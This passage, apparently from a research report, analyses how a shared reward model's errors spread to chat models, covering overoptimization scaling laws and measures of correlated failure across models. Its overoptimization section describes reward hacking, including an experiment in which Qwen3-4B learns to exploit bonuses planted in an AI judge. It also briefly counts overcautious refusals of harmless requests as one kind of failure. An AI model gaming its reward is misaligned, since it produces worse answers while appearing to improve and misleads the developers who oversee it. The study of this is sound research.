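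Results from Razin and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how far a policy gets in practice. They put all scores on a common scale and measured how much the scores vary across a policy's answers to the same prompt, reporting the average variance. If those scores are normally distributed, the optimum raises the average score by the variance divided by beta. For a small Pythia model that they trained with the reward model RM-Gemma-2B, the variance was 0.549, so the predicted rise is about 11 standard deviations. After two epochs of training, the actual rise was 0.47 standard deviations.

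A policy at the optimum for a beta of about 1.2 would have moved that far. The same calculation for 12 combinations of policy and reward model gives values between about 0.7 and 1.9. A beta of 1 therefore fairly describes a short training run of this kind, even though the setting in the code implies far stronger optimization. Razin and colleagues note that stopping after a few epochs is common. Stopping early limits how much of a reward model's error reaches the policy, but developers who train for longer lose some of that protection.

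Reinforcement learning also can't reward an answer that the policy never writes. The equation multiplies the odds of every answer, even one with a probability of one in a billion, but in training the reward model scores only sampled answers. An error on an extremely rare answer therefore has no effect until the policy produces it. Offline methods lack this safeguard because their data can contain answers that the policy would never have written.

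Razin and colleagues proved a formal version of the point about sampling. The time a policy needs to improve by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises their lower bound tenfold. Even with a reward model that ordered every pair correctly, training would make little progress if the model gave nearly equal scores to all the answers the policy is likely to write.

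Another of their theorems concerns two policies and two reward models. Each reward model gives a high score to one good answer and the same low score to everything else, but the high-scoring answer differs between them. A policy that already writes the first answer fairly often learns quickly from the first reward model and arbitrarily slowly from the second, while the reverse holds for a policy that tends to write the second answer. The proof uses good answers, but the same reasoning applies to a bad answer that gets a high score by mistake. An error in a shared reward model can therefore affect one developer's chat model and have little effect on another's.

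### When the reward model and the policy don't match

The 17 training runs by Malik and colleagues are the most direct test of how different reward models affect the same policy. The policy was the instruction-tuned version of Tülu 3 8B, which averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The table also gives the reward models' results in best-of-N sampling with 16 answers. The two sets of averages cover different benchmarks, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

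| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | After PPO | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tülu 3, with matching prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Two built on Tülu 3, with Skywork data only | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |
| Three deliberately poor ones | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |

The three reward models with the best benchmark scores barely improved the policy. Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same pretrained base, so the mismatch between them arose entirely in the later stages of training. A second run with a smaller beta gave the same pattern. Among the nine matched reward models, large differences in benchmark accuracy had almost no effect on the result, and the best policy came from one that scored only 55.6. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) had already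 noted that a higher score on reward-model benchmarks doesn't necessarily produce a better policy.

The clearest sign that a policy learns a reward model's errors comes from the poor reward models that Malik and colleagues trained on preference data with reversed labels. The worst scored 6.1 on RewardBench 2, far below the 25 or so expected from guessing, and training with it lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0. But this reward model was wrong about nearly everything, which any developer would notice. The experiment can't show how many of an ordinary reward model's more selective errors a policy learns, because Malik and colleagues report average scores and not which questions each policy got wrong.

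In the best-of-16 test, the mismatched reward models performed best. Choosing among finished answers requires only that they be ranked correctly, whereas PPO updates the policy step by step and goes wrong if the scores are misleading during that process. Most of the known cases of sharing, including SimPO and the first Apertus, used the reward model to score or rank existing answers, not as a live reward. Those uses resemble best-of-N sampling more than PPO, so a reward model's judgements, good and bad, may transfer more easily between model families in these cases. No experiment has tested this directly.

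Razin and colleagues also varied the policy, training several small models with each of four public reward models. They measured true quality with ArmoRM, which stood in for human judgement. The table shows the rise in true quality for three of the policies, with the rise in the score used for training in brackets. Both are in standard deviations of the scores for the starting policy's answers.

| Reward model | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B, tuned by the researchers | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct |
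|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.176 (0.322) | 0.280 (0.487) | 0.105 (0.194) |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.148 (0.272) | 0.278 (0.484) | 0.124 (0.232) |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.173 (0.457) | 0.320 (0.743) | 0.097 (0.213) |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.108 (0.474) | 0.274 (0.898) | 0.101 (0.339) |

RM-Tulu-V2-8B was the best choice for the researchers' version of Llama 3.2 1B and the worst for Meta's own Instruct version, although the differences in the last column are small. Scores from RM-Gemma-2B, the least accurate of the four, always rose the most, without a matching gain in quality. The gap between its score gain and the quality gain was 0.62 for the researchers' Llama model and 0.24 for Meta's, so the researchers' model moved much further towards the errors that both had been exposed to.

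Reward variance explains part of this. All four reward models gave the Instruct model's answers more similar scores, with variances of 0.26 to 0.34, compared with 0.50 to 0.64 for the researchers' version. The Instruct model therefore had less to learn from any of them, whether their rewards were accurate or mistaken. The experiment treats scores from ArmoRM, itself a reward model, as true quality, so ArmoRM's errors count as true quality too.

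A shared reward model also has to judge answers from policies that did not exist when its developers collected their data. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, distinguished failure on unseen prompts from failure on answers by unseen models. They added a penalty on extreme scores to the usual training loss. In reinforcement learning with reward models of 8 billion parameters, the change made the policy's answers 40% shorter and raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 7%. Apparently, much of the length that the ordinary reward model had encouraged did not help the reader. A reward model that generalizes better may remove some errors from every chat model trained with it, but it is also more likely to pass its remaining errors to policies of every kind.

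### Overoptimization

If developers keep optimizing, the reward model's score can continue to rise while the answers get worse. Researchers call this overoptimization, or reward hacking when the policy exploits a particular flaw. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's preferences, optimized policies against the proxies, and checked the results with the gold model.

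For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed a simple curve. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain is

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy's size and the amount of data behind it. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. The gain falls back to nothing at $d = e^{a/b}$, which is $e$ times as far, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Beyond that point the developer would have done better not to train at all.

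Gao and colleagues also compared larger and smaller policies. The larger ones started out better and gained less from optimization, but gold scores peaked at a very similar KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also very similar. Developers who share a reward model may therefore see gold scores start to fall at a similar KL divergence, even if their chat models differ in size. A KL penalty didn't measurably improve the gold score a policy reached at a given KL divergence, so its benefit lies in limiting how far the policy moves from its starting point.

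The rising part of the curve follows from the exponential formula. For normally distributed scores with standard deviation $\sigma$, the optimum raises the average score by $\sigma^2/\beta$ at a KL divergence of $K = \sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$, so the gain is $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The fall is harder to explain, because if a score were the sum of true quality and an independent, normally distributed error, optimization would raise both in fixed proportion and quality would never drop. The errors that cause overoptimization must therefore be of a different kind, such as large mistakes concentrated among answers with extreme scores.

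DPO and related methods have the same problem, even though they train no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's judgements and found that the same curve fits these methods. Correcting for answer length didn't stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

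The newest scaling law adds the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that in a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, the gain can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and $p$ is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the second term, further optimization can't add any quality, though it still moves the policy towards higher scores. The second term grows very slowly. Even if $p$ is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 37%.

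They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they drew up to 8,192 answers per prompt and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-$N$ sampling reached at any $N$. For the smallest proxy, the square root of $\ln M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak. Plain $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the experiment is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula, although the square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies.

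Developers who share a reward model have the same $M$, so the theory gives them all roughly the same sensible limit on optimization. None of them can raise it by using a better policy or more computing power. This limit also depends on a number that the reward model's publisher knows better than its users do. A developer who has only the reward model's own score will see that score keep rising steadily after optimization passes the limit.

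Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put known flaws into an AI judge to see when the model being trained began to exploit them. The judge scored answers against written criteria, and the researchers added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer contained a certain feature, such as particular words or self-praise. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-4B with four such flaws on two datasets. In six of the eight runs, the total reward kept climbing while the reward without the bonus stalled or fell. On a health benchmark, training with the self-praise bonus lowered the model's score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a flaw raised it to 47.4.

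The exploitation began anywhere between step 68 and step 478. It began earlier when good answers already tended to contain the rewarded feature, because improving the answers also made the feature more common. Two developers using the same flawed reward model could therefore get very different results by stopping training at different steps.

### Errors that agree across prompts

A policy uses one set of weights for all prompts, so what it learns on one prompt affects its answers to others. Reward errors that consistently go in the same direction therefore influence it much more than errors that vary randomly between prompts. Suppose a reward model scores long answers too high on some prompts and too low on others, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 1. Averaged over 10,000 prompts, these errors push the policy towards longer or shorter answers with a strength of only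 about 0.01. A steady bias of 0.1 in favour of length is a tenth the size of the typical error on a single prompt, but averaging doesn't shrink it, so its overall effect is ten times as strong.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested this mechanism in a setting small enough that they could calculate every probability exactly. Their policy was a tiny transformer that multiplied single digits, and a program rewarded its answers to 64 problems. For each problem, the program accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. They kept the number of these errors fixed and varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer.

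The effect of training on a wrong answer depended on how many problems it was accepted on. The exponential formula doesn't predict this, because under it training leaves the odds between two equally rewarded answers unchanged. Wrong answers should therefore have kept their share of accepted answers, about 13%. The share instead fell to 2.5% when each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, because the other 63 problems all pushed its probability down. With sampled GRPO training, the share of a wrong answer accepted on every problem rose by about 66 percentage points. Training switched from suppressing a wrong answer to amplifying it when it was accepted on roughly 27% of problems.

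When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems that accepted a wrong answer no longer made a difference, so the shared weights were responsible for the effect. They also compared two ways of removing the same number of errors from the checking program. Removing the one wrong answer common to all problems led to higher final accuracy than removing the scattered ones, by 8 points at one learning rate and 38 at a higher one.

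The size of these effects may not carry over to chat models. The policy had about 100,000 parameters, the program returned only pass or fail, and a shared error was always an identical two-digit string. At the highest learning rates, training amplified even isolated errors. But the basic mechanism is present in any neural network, because gradients from many prompts add up in the same weights. Aouad and colleagues found a related pattern when they added random noise that changed about a third of the labels used to train their reward models. The peak reward still grew with the amount of data in much the same way.

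Developers rarely train on the same prompts, so each encounters different scattered errors in a shared reward model, and most of these cancel out or stay confined to a few prompts. A consistent bias shifts every developer's model in the same direction, whichever prompts they choose. The errors most likely to survive training are therefore also the ones most likely to be common to several chat models. Best-of-N sampling at inference time is an exception, because even an isolated error can determine which answer is selected for its prompt.

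Training on prompts from different domains still offers some protection. In experiments by Wang, Hao and colleagues, a bonus for a particular format took over training on an instruction-following dataset but never on a health dataset, while a bonus for phrases of blessing took over only on the health dataset. The researchers suggest that the policy wrote such answers too rarely in the other domain to find the bonus. If a medical chatbot and a general assistant are trained with the same reward model, an error in it may therefore appear in only one of them.

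Later training stages can remove an error or leave it in place. If each stage reached its optimum and started from the result of the one before, their effects on the log-odds would add up. In the example of the three developers, the shared error left a reward difference of +2 at a beta of 1. A later reward that put the flawed answer one point behind, at a beta of 0.5, would subtract 2 and return each model to its original log-odds. But a later reward that gave both answers the same score would change nothing. For instance, a program that checks only the final number in a mathematics answer can't undo a learned habit of padding the explanation. Shared errors are likely to last longest in style, tone and judgement, which developers seldom have any other way to check.

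## Counting the failures that all chat models share

If a shared reward model's errors reach several chat models, those models should fail the same prompts more often than they would by chance. Bommasani and colleagues proposed a simple measure of this that requires only the models' results on a common set of prompts. A high value is harder to explain, because unrelated models also tend to fail the same difficult prompts.

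### The homogenization measure

A systemic failure is a case that every system in a group fails. If the systems failed independently, the rate of systemic failures would be the product of their separate failure rates. Bommasani and colleagues divide the observed rate by that product:

$$H = \frac{\text{share of cases that all } k \text{ systems fail}}{f_1 \times f_2 \times \dots \times f_k}$$

Here $f_1$ to $f_k$ are the separate failure rates. For chat models, a case is a prompt or a user. A value of 1 means joint failures are as common as independence predicts, and a higher value means outcomes are homogenized.

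Suppose three chat models each fail 100 of 1,000 prompts. If their failures were independent, we would expect all three to fail about one prompt in common, since 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 is 0.1%. If they fail 20 prompts in common, $H$ is 20. In that case, when one model fails a prompt, the other two both fail it 20% of the time, rather than the 1% expected under independence.

The models can't all fail together on more prompts than any one of them fails, so the ratio here can be at most 10% divided by 0.1%, or 100. For three models that each fail half of all prompts, the maximum is only 4. Bommasani and colleagues chose a ratio so that a low average error rate wouldn't hide the few people whom every system fails, but its values aren't directly comparable between accurate and inaccurate groups of models.

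Small test sets make the measure unreliable. Even if the three models in the example failed independently, there would be a 26% chance that all three failed the same two or more of the 1,000 prompts, which would put $H$ at 2 or above.

### What counts as a failure

A chat model can fail by giving a wrong answer, refusing a harmless request, or helping with a harmful one. Counting these separately is best. On a test set that mixes harmless and harmful requests, an overcautious model fails only the harmless ones and a reckless model fails only the harmful ones, so they never fail the same prompt and $H$ is 0. This shows only that they differ in caution, and they might still make the same factual mistakes.

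Diversity among models makes it more likely that at least one gives a user a good answer, but also that at least one complies with a harmful request. If three independent models each comply with 10% of harmful requests, at least one of them complies with 27%. If all three comply with the same 10%, trying all of them gets an attacker no further than trying one, so homogenization would limit the damage in this case, even though it hurts ordinary users.

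Chat models can also answer the same prompt differently, so the number of shared failures depends on how many answers researchers collect. Suppose three models each fail a prompt 40% of the time. If each gives one answer independently, all three fail 6.4% of the time. If researchers record each model's more common result over many answers, they will count three successes.

Counting failures by user requires deciding how many bad answers amount to a failure. For a search engine, Bommasani and colleagues suggest using the share of a person's queries that return poor results. This measure could reveal that every model serves speakers of a certain dialect badly, even if no single prompt makes all the models fail. The measure would also require linking the same person's records across competing products, which raises privacy problems. Counting by prompt avoids these problems because anyone can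 send the same prompts to every open model.

### Hard prompts look like monoculture

Suppose that a tenth of the prompts are hard and each model fails 82% of them, while each fails only 2% of the rest. Every model then fails 10% overall, as before. Let the three models err independently on any given prompt, so that they share nothing except the test. They all fail together at a rate of

$$0.1 \times 0.82^3 + 0.9 \times 0.02^3 \approx 5.5\%$$

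which makes $H$ about 55. The value of 20 in the first example is well below this, so it could easily have come from difficulty alone.

If each model's failure rate on a prompt is its average rate multiplied by the prompt's relative difficulty $d$, where $d$ averages 1, then $H$ for $k$ models is the average of $d^k$. It depends only on the number of models and how much prompts vary in difficulty. In the example, $d$ is 8.2 for hard prompts and 0.2 for easy ones. On the same prompts, and with no sharing in either case, two models would give an $H$ of 6.8 and five would give about 3,700. A larger group of models can therefore look far more homogenized than a smaller one only because it is larger.

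To find the effect of a shared reward model, researchers need a comparison group of models that were trained with different reward models but answer the same prompts and have similar failure rates. If both groups have an $H$ of 20, there is no evidence that sharing a reward model had an effect.

Correcting for difficulty is a less reliable substitute. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) kept independence as its main baseline because what is hard for one kind of model may be easy for another, or for a person. If the difficulty ratings come from the models under study, a blind spot they all got from one reward model would make certain prompts look hard, and the correction would remove the shared failures that researchers were looking for. Ratings from people or unrelated models would avoid this.

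### Joint failures in commercial systems

Toups and colleagues measured joint failures in products that people used, drawing on an existing audit of commercial services from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Baidu. The audit covered 11 datasets for recognizing spoken commands, emotions in faces, and positive or negative opinions in text, with three services tested on each. On every dataset, all three services failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

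The published failure rates are enough to calculate $H$. Four of the datasets show how widely it varies:

| Dataset | Best service fails | All three fail | $H$ | Share of the best service's failures common to all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 13.6% | 4.3% | 3 | 32% |
| Facial emotions (RAFDB) | 28.3% | 15.2% | 4 | 54% |
| Shopping reviews (SHOP) | 7.8% | 3.9% | 43 | 50% |
| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9% | 1.0% | about 260 | 53% |

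The last column shows a measure that Bommasani and colleagues call MinExp, which is the fraction of the best product's failures that would remain if users could also try all the others. It always lies between 0 and 1, and it is 0.2 in the example with three chat models. They suggest it may suit products that people can choose between. On both RAFDB and FLUENT, a little over half of the best service's failures were also failures for both other services, yet $H$ is 65 times as high on FLUENT, where all three services are much more accurate.

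Homogenization can also be measured as the difference between the observed and predicted rates, but the difference and the ratio can lead to opposite conclusions. In one of the emotion datasets, where ten people had labelled each image, the difference was largest for images on which the labellers disagreed, while the ratio was largest for those on which they agreed.

Difficulty explained part of the pattern. A model with two levels of difficulty, like the one above, fitted the data best when roughly a quarter of the cases were about 3.5 times as hard as average. Those values alone would give an $H$ of about 11 for three services. But the services also failed together more often than expected on images that all ten people had labelled the same way, so human disagreement can't be the whole explanation. Toups and colleagues suspected that shared components also contributed, but they couldn't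 test this because little is known about how the companies built their systems.

They also compared two skin-cancer classifiers with two dermatologists on 656 images. The dermatologists' results were even more homogenized than the classifiers', although people don't share an algorithm. On the 356 images that both dermatologists got right, the classifiers failed together no more often than they would if their errors were independent. The excess joint failures were on images that at least one dermatologist got wrong. Two doctors and two classifiers provide only limited evidence, but it fits the idea that some cases are hard for almost everyone.

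Improvements to individual services did little to reduce joint failures. When Amazon's service improved on a set of Chinese reviews between 2020 and 2021, it corrected 78 cases that all three services had failed but introduced 78 new joint failures. Across all the improvements in the audit, cases that both other services had failed made up 27% of the improving service's errors but only about 10% of its gains. Developers of chat models could likewise raise their benchmark scores every year without fixing most of the failures their models share.

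### Experiments with shared data and shared models

Researchers have to vary the sharing themselves to find out whether it causes homogenization. Bommasani and colleagues did this with the credit and census records mentioned earlier. The credit data described 1,000 German contracts, and the models predicted either whether a loan was good or whether it exceeded a certain amount. Three models used US census records to predict a person's employment, income relative to the poverty line, and health insurance.

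In the "fixed" condition, every model trained on the same $n$ people, while in the "disjoint" condition, each trained on a different $n$ people from the same dataset. The researchers used four types of model, from logistic regression to small neural networks, and averaged 25 runs for each sample size. Error rates were nearly identical in the two conditions, so any difference in $H$ had to come from the overlap in the data. $H$ was generally higher in the fixed condition, with some exceptions, and the two conditions converged as the samples grew. One reason for the exceptions is that few people were failed by every model, so the counts were unstable.

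Homogenization was also much stronger for individuals than for racial groups, for which values stayed near 1. To see how this can happen, suppose two chat models fail on the same half of the English prompts and the same half of the Hindi prompts. For individual prompts, $H$ is 0.5 divided by 0.25, or 2. Researchers who know only the failure rates for each language would calculate a joint failure rate of 0.25 in both languages and get an $H$ of 1. Researchers who look only at average scores by language or topic can therefore miss a complete overlap in failures.

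The models in the fixed condition were trained on data about the same people but learned to predict different labels, such as employment and insurance. By contrast, developers who share a reward model usually train on different prompts with the same source of labels. The experiment therefore supports the general idea that a common training signal can cause common failures, but it gives little evidence of how strong the effect would be for reward models.

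The experiments with shared pretrained models gave mixed results. In the test with photographs of celebrities, training from scratch gave the most homogeneous outcomes. Bommasani and colleagues also used CLIP in that test, either freezing its weights and training only a simple classifier on its output ("probing") or adjusting all of its weights (fine-tuning). As they expected, probing gave more homogeneous outcomes than fine-tuning, since it keeps more of the shared model.

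The text experiments used the language model RoBERTa and four classification datasets. Probing again produced more homogeneous outcomes than fine-tuning. A third method, which changed fewer than 0.1% of the weights, produced outcomes about as homogeneous as those from fine-tuning all the weights, so the number of shared weights is a poor predictor of homogeneity. These experiments measured homogeneity only for groups, because the four datasets had no individuals in common. Chat models trained with the same reward model needn't share any weights, so neither set of experiments shows how homogeneous their outcomes will be.

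### One vendor and 156 employers

The best evidence from real decisions comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which studies about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that screens applicants by how they play online games. Pymetrics built custom models for each client, using at least 50 of the client's current employees as examples of success. But 12 of the games were the same for every position, and an applicant's results stayed on file for 330 days. Only 42 models served more than one company, so employers mostly shared data and methods.

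Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. For people who applied to ten, the figure was 4%. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If every position had rejected applicants independently at that rate, only about 3% and 0.02% would have been rejected from all their positions. The observed figures were also significantly higher than the study's own baseline, which used each position's actual rejection rate.

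For comparison, they used an experiment by the economist Patrick Kline and colleagues, who sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Those companies had no common screening system, and their joint rejections were almost exactly as frequent as they would be if each company decided independently. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues suggest that the excess in their own data may therefore be specific to relying on one provider.

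This comparison doesn't remove the problem of difficulty. Kline and colleagues designed their invented applications to be about equally appealing. The real applicants to pymetrics' clients surely varied more, and weak ones would have collected many rejections even from unrelated systems. Some of the difference between the two datasets must come from this, but we can't tell from the study how much.

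In the same study, the researchers simulated what would happen if people applied more widely. They had pymetrics run 495 of its models on 939 real applicants. Every applicant got at least 52 recommendations, so nobody was rejected by all the models. When each person applied only to a random selection of positions that similar applicants had tried, it took 25 applications to bring the rate of universal rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

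### Two companion measures

In that simulation, 25 related models offered applicants about as much protection as ten independent ones. There is a standard formula for this kind of conversion. Suppose that $N$ models make errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and that the errors of every pair have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of their average error is $\sigma^2(1 + (N-1)\rho)/N$. For independent models, it would be $\sigma^2$ divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent models:

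$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

Ten models with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.7 independent ones. Adding more helps very little, because the effective number can never exceed $1/\rho$, or 3.3 in this case. (The effective number of checkpoints, discussed earlier, uses the same idea but describes how evenly developers spread their choices.)

The formula is exact for averages, which makes it useful if someone wants to combine several models' scores. It can mislead if the question is whether all the models fail. The table gives both measures for three models that each fail 10% of prompts:

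| How the models fail | All three fail | $H$ | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.1% | 1 | 3 |
| Together on 2% of prompts, otherwise alone | 2% | 20 | 2.5 |
| Independently, apart from prompt difficulty | 5.5% | 55 | 1.3 |
| Always together | 10% | 100 | 1 |

In the second row, joint failures are 20 times as common as they would be under independence, even though the effective number is a reassuring 2.5 out of 3. The formula uses only correlations between pairs, which don't determine how often three or more models fail together. The third row shows that difficulty can distort the effective number just as much as it can distort $H$.

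These measures can also understate how much failures overlap when models differ in accuracy. Suppose one model fails 1% of prompts and a second fails 10%, including every prompt that the first one fails. Switching to the second model never helps a user when the first one fails. Yet the correlation between their failures is only 0.30, the highest possible for those failure rates, and the effective number is 1.5.

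The other companion measure is how often models give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had got wrong and counted how often they picked the same option. Because the measure only uses these questions, two accurate models don't score highly just for usually being right. On one dataset with three wrong options per question, pairs agreed about 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected if they chose among the wrong options at random.

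Unlike $H$, this measure distinguishes between models that give the same wrong answer and models that give different ones. A user who compares two models learns that at least one is wrong when their answers differ, but gains false confidence when they give the same wrong answer. The measure could also help trace the cause, since researchers could check whether the models' shared reward model scores that answer too highly.

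A tempting wrong option can produce the same result, however. If models that err pick one wrong option 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time, independent models will agree on 66% of their joint errors. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for such near misses or for differences in difficulty. It also doesn't account for how often joint errors occur, so two models that both fail one prompt in a million could have perfect agreement. The measure is almost meaningless for refusals, because they are all much alike. For open-ended answers, someone also has to decide when two mistakes are the same.

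### Jobs are scarce and good answers are not

The original argument that homogenization is harmful is about exclusion. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued that shutting the same people out everywhere is unfair to them even if the algorithm is accurate overall, as Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Algorithmic Pluralism*. Bommasani and colleagues add that the harm has a threshold. Being refused one job or loan is a normal part of life, but people who are refused every job can't support themselves or take part in society as equals.

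Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, question whether monoculture makes such exclusion more common. In their model, firms can't see an applicant's true value, only a noisy estimate of it, which is either the same for all firms or independent for each. Each firm makes offers to everyone whose estimate is above its cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best. The cutoffs adjust until every job is filled. There are fewer jobs than applicants, so the same number of applicants are left without work whether the estimates are shared or independent.

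A case with two firms shows why the cutoffs matter. Suppose each firm would accept the top half of applicants. Half of the applicants get no offer if the firms share their scores, but only a quarter get none if the scores are independent. If there are jobs for only half of the applicants, however, firms with independent scores must each cut their acceptance rate to about 29%, which again leaves half of the applicants without an offer.

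Sharing an estimate does change who is left out. With many firms and well-behaved noise, firms that estimate independently hire almost only the best applicants, because a strong applicant is very likely to impress at least one of them. Firms that share an estimate miss some strong applicants whom it happens to undervalue. But everyone hired under monoculture gets their first choice, since an applicant who clears the cutoff at one firm clears it at all of them.

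Hedden and Raghavan use this point to defend shared hiring algorithms. They add that assuming a fixed cutoff means assuming there are more jobs when firms use different algorithms. They also doubt that passing an initial screening is worth much to someone who doesn't get the job. This limits what the pymetrics study can establish, because it counted recommendations, not jobs. The vendor's cutoff was fixed, so correlated models could leave more people without a recommendation even if employment stayed the same.

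Kim and colleagues simulated both situations with language models ranking real résumés. When 20 firms each interviewed their top quarter of applicants, random rankings would have left only 0.3% of applicants without an interview, but about 20% got none when each firm used a randomly chosen language model. They then simulated a market with 60 applicants and 30 firms with one job each. Thirty applicants go without a job whichever models the firms use, but those who were hired got employers they liked better when all the firms shared a single model.

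Chat models resemble the interviews, because one user getting a good answer doesn't prevent another from getting one. In the example with three chat models, independent failures would leave one prompt in 1,000 without a good answer, while the observed overlap leaves 20 in 1,000, and no market mechanism reduces that number to one. The reply to the exclusion argument therefore fails for chat models.

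The absence of scarcity also means that an argument about groups that Hedden and Raghavan reject for hiring works for chat models. With 100 candidates and 90 firms that have one job each, a candidate whom every algorithm ranks second can still lose every job to someone else. A group can therefore be shut out under independent algorithms even if not all 90 rank its members in the bottom tenth. But speakers of a minority language don't have to outrank anyone to get a good answer. They miss out only if every chat model fails them, which is less likely if the models have different flaws.

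Some good answers are scarce in effect, such as a tip about a cheap flat or an undervalued share, which is worth less if everyone gets it. The harm also varies a great deal with the prompt. Nobody is excluded from anything important if every chat model fails to solve a riddle, but wrong answers to a medical question could do serious damage, although the user may still be able to ask a doctor. Jain and colleagues judge a bottleneck by how many people and opportunities it affects and how strictly it controls access. By that standard, a chat model is usually a milder bottleneck than a hiring system, because people have other ways to find an answer.

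### People who use only one chat model

A more serious objection is that many people probably ask only one chat model. Toups and colleagues make a similar distinction between job seekers, who deal with many firms, and buyers of voice assistants, who typically choose one. Someone whose only chat model fails on 10% of prompts gets a bad answer 10% of the time, regardless of how the other models behave.

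The size of the effect therefore depends on how many people try another model. Suppose users send 10,000 prompts to one model and it fails on 1,000. If everyone then tried both of the other models, at least one would succeed on 990 of the failed prompts under independence and on 800 with the overlap in the example, a difference of 190. If only 5% of users did so, the figures would be 49.5 and 40, a difference of 9.5. Users also have to notice that an answer is bad before they have a reason to try another model, which is easy with a refusal but much harder with a confident mistake.

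Joint failures can still affect people who never switch models. If a rival model answers a question correctly, a friend or a journalist may point out the mistake, and users may start to leave until the developer fixes it. When every model fails in the same way, no rival offers a better answer to point to or a reason to switch. Toups and colleagues note that a company usually can't see whom its competitors have failed, and that no single company is responsible for the people whom all of them fail.

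## Whether shared rewards make chat models fail alike

Chat models from different companies make the same mistakes far more often than they would by chance. This alone doesn't show that reward models are the cause, because the companies also pretrain on much of the same public text, and many tune their models on answers that other models generated.

### Mistakes that different companies' models share

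Kim and colleagues found the 60% agreement on joint errors mentioned earlier, nearly twice the chance rate, by averaging across 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. They found the same pattern among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where the average pair agreed on 42.3% of joint errors. Chance agreement there is 12.7%, because most of the questions have nine wrong options.

Some pairs of models agreed more than others. On the Hugging Face questions, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to agreement, and sharing an architecture added 7.6. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy made a bigger difference. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average would give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both missed. The questions that more accurate models still miss may be those with the most tempting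 wrong options or an incorrect official answer.

The analysis had no variable for the reward model or the preference data. A company's models often share both their pretraining text and their preference data, so the effect of having the same developer can't be attributed to one or the other. Some sharing may also not be public. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

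*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which come from three different laboratories and have since been replaced by newer models. Each model gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Leaving out questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training barely changed the result.

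Much of that correlation may come from how Spiro defined an error, as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), because the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Suppose half the questions resolve as yes, and two forecasters independently pick random probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.25. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each forecaster's probabilities 0.0625, so the errors correlate at 0.25/0.3125, or 0.8. Spiro notes that human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from other research and may be based on a different measure. A more convincing sign of a shared bias is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

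### Open-ended answers

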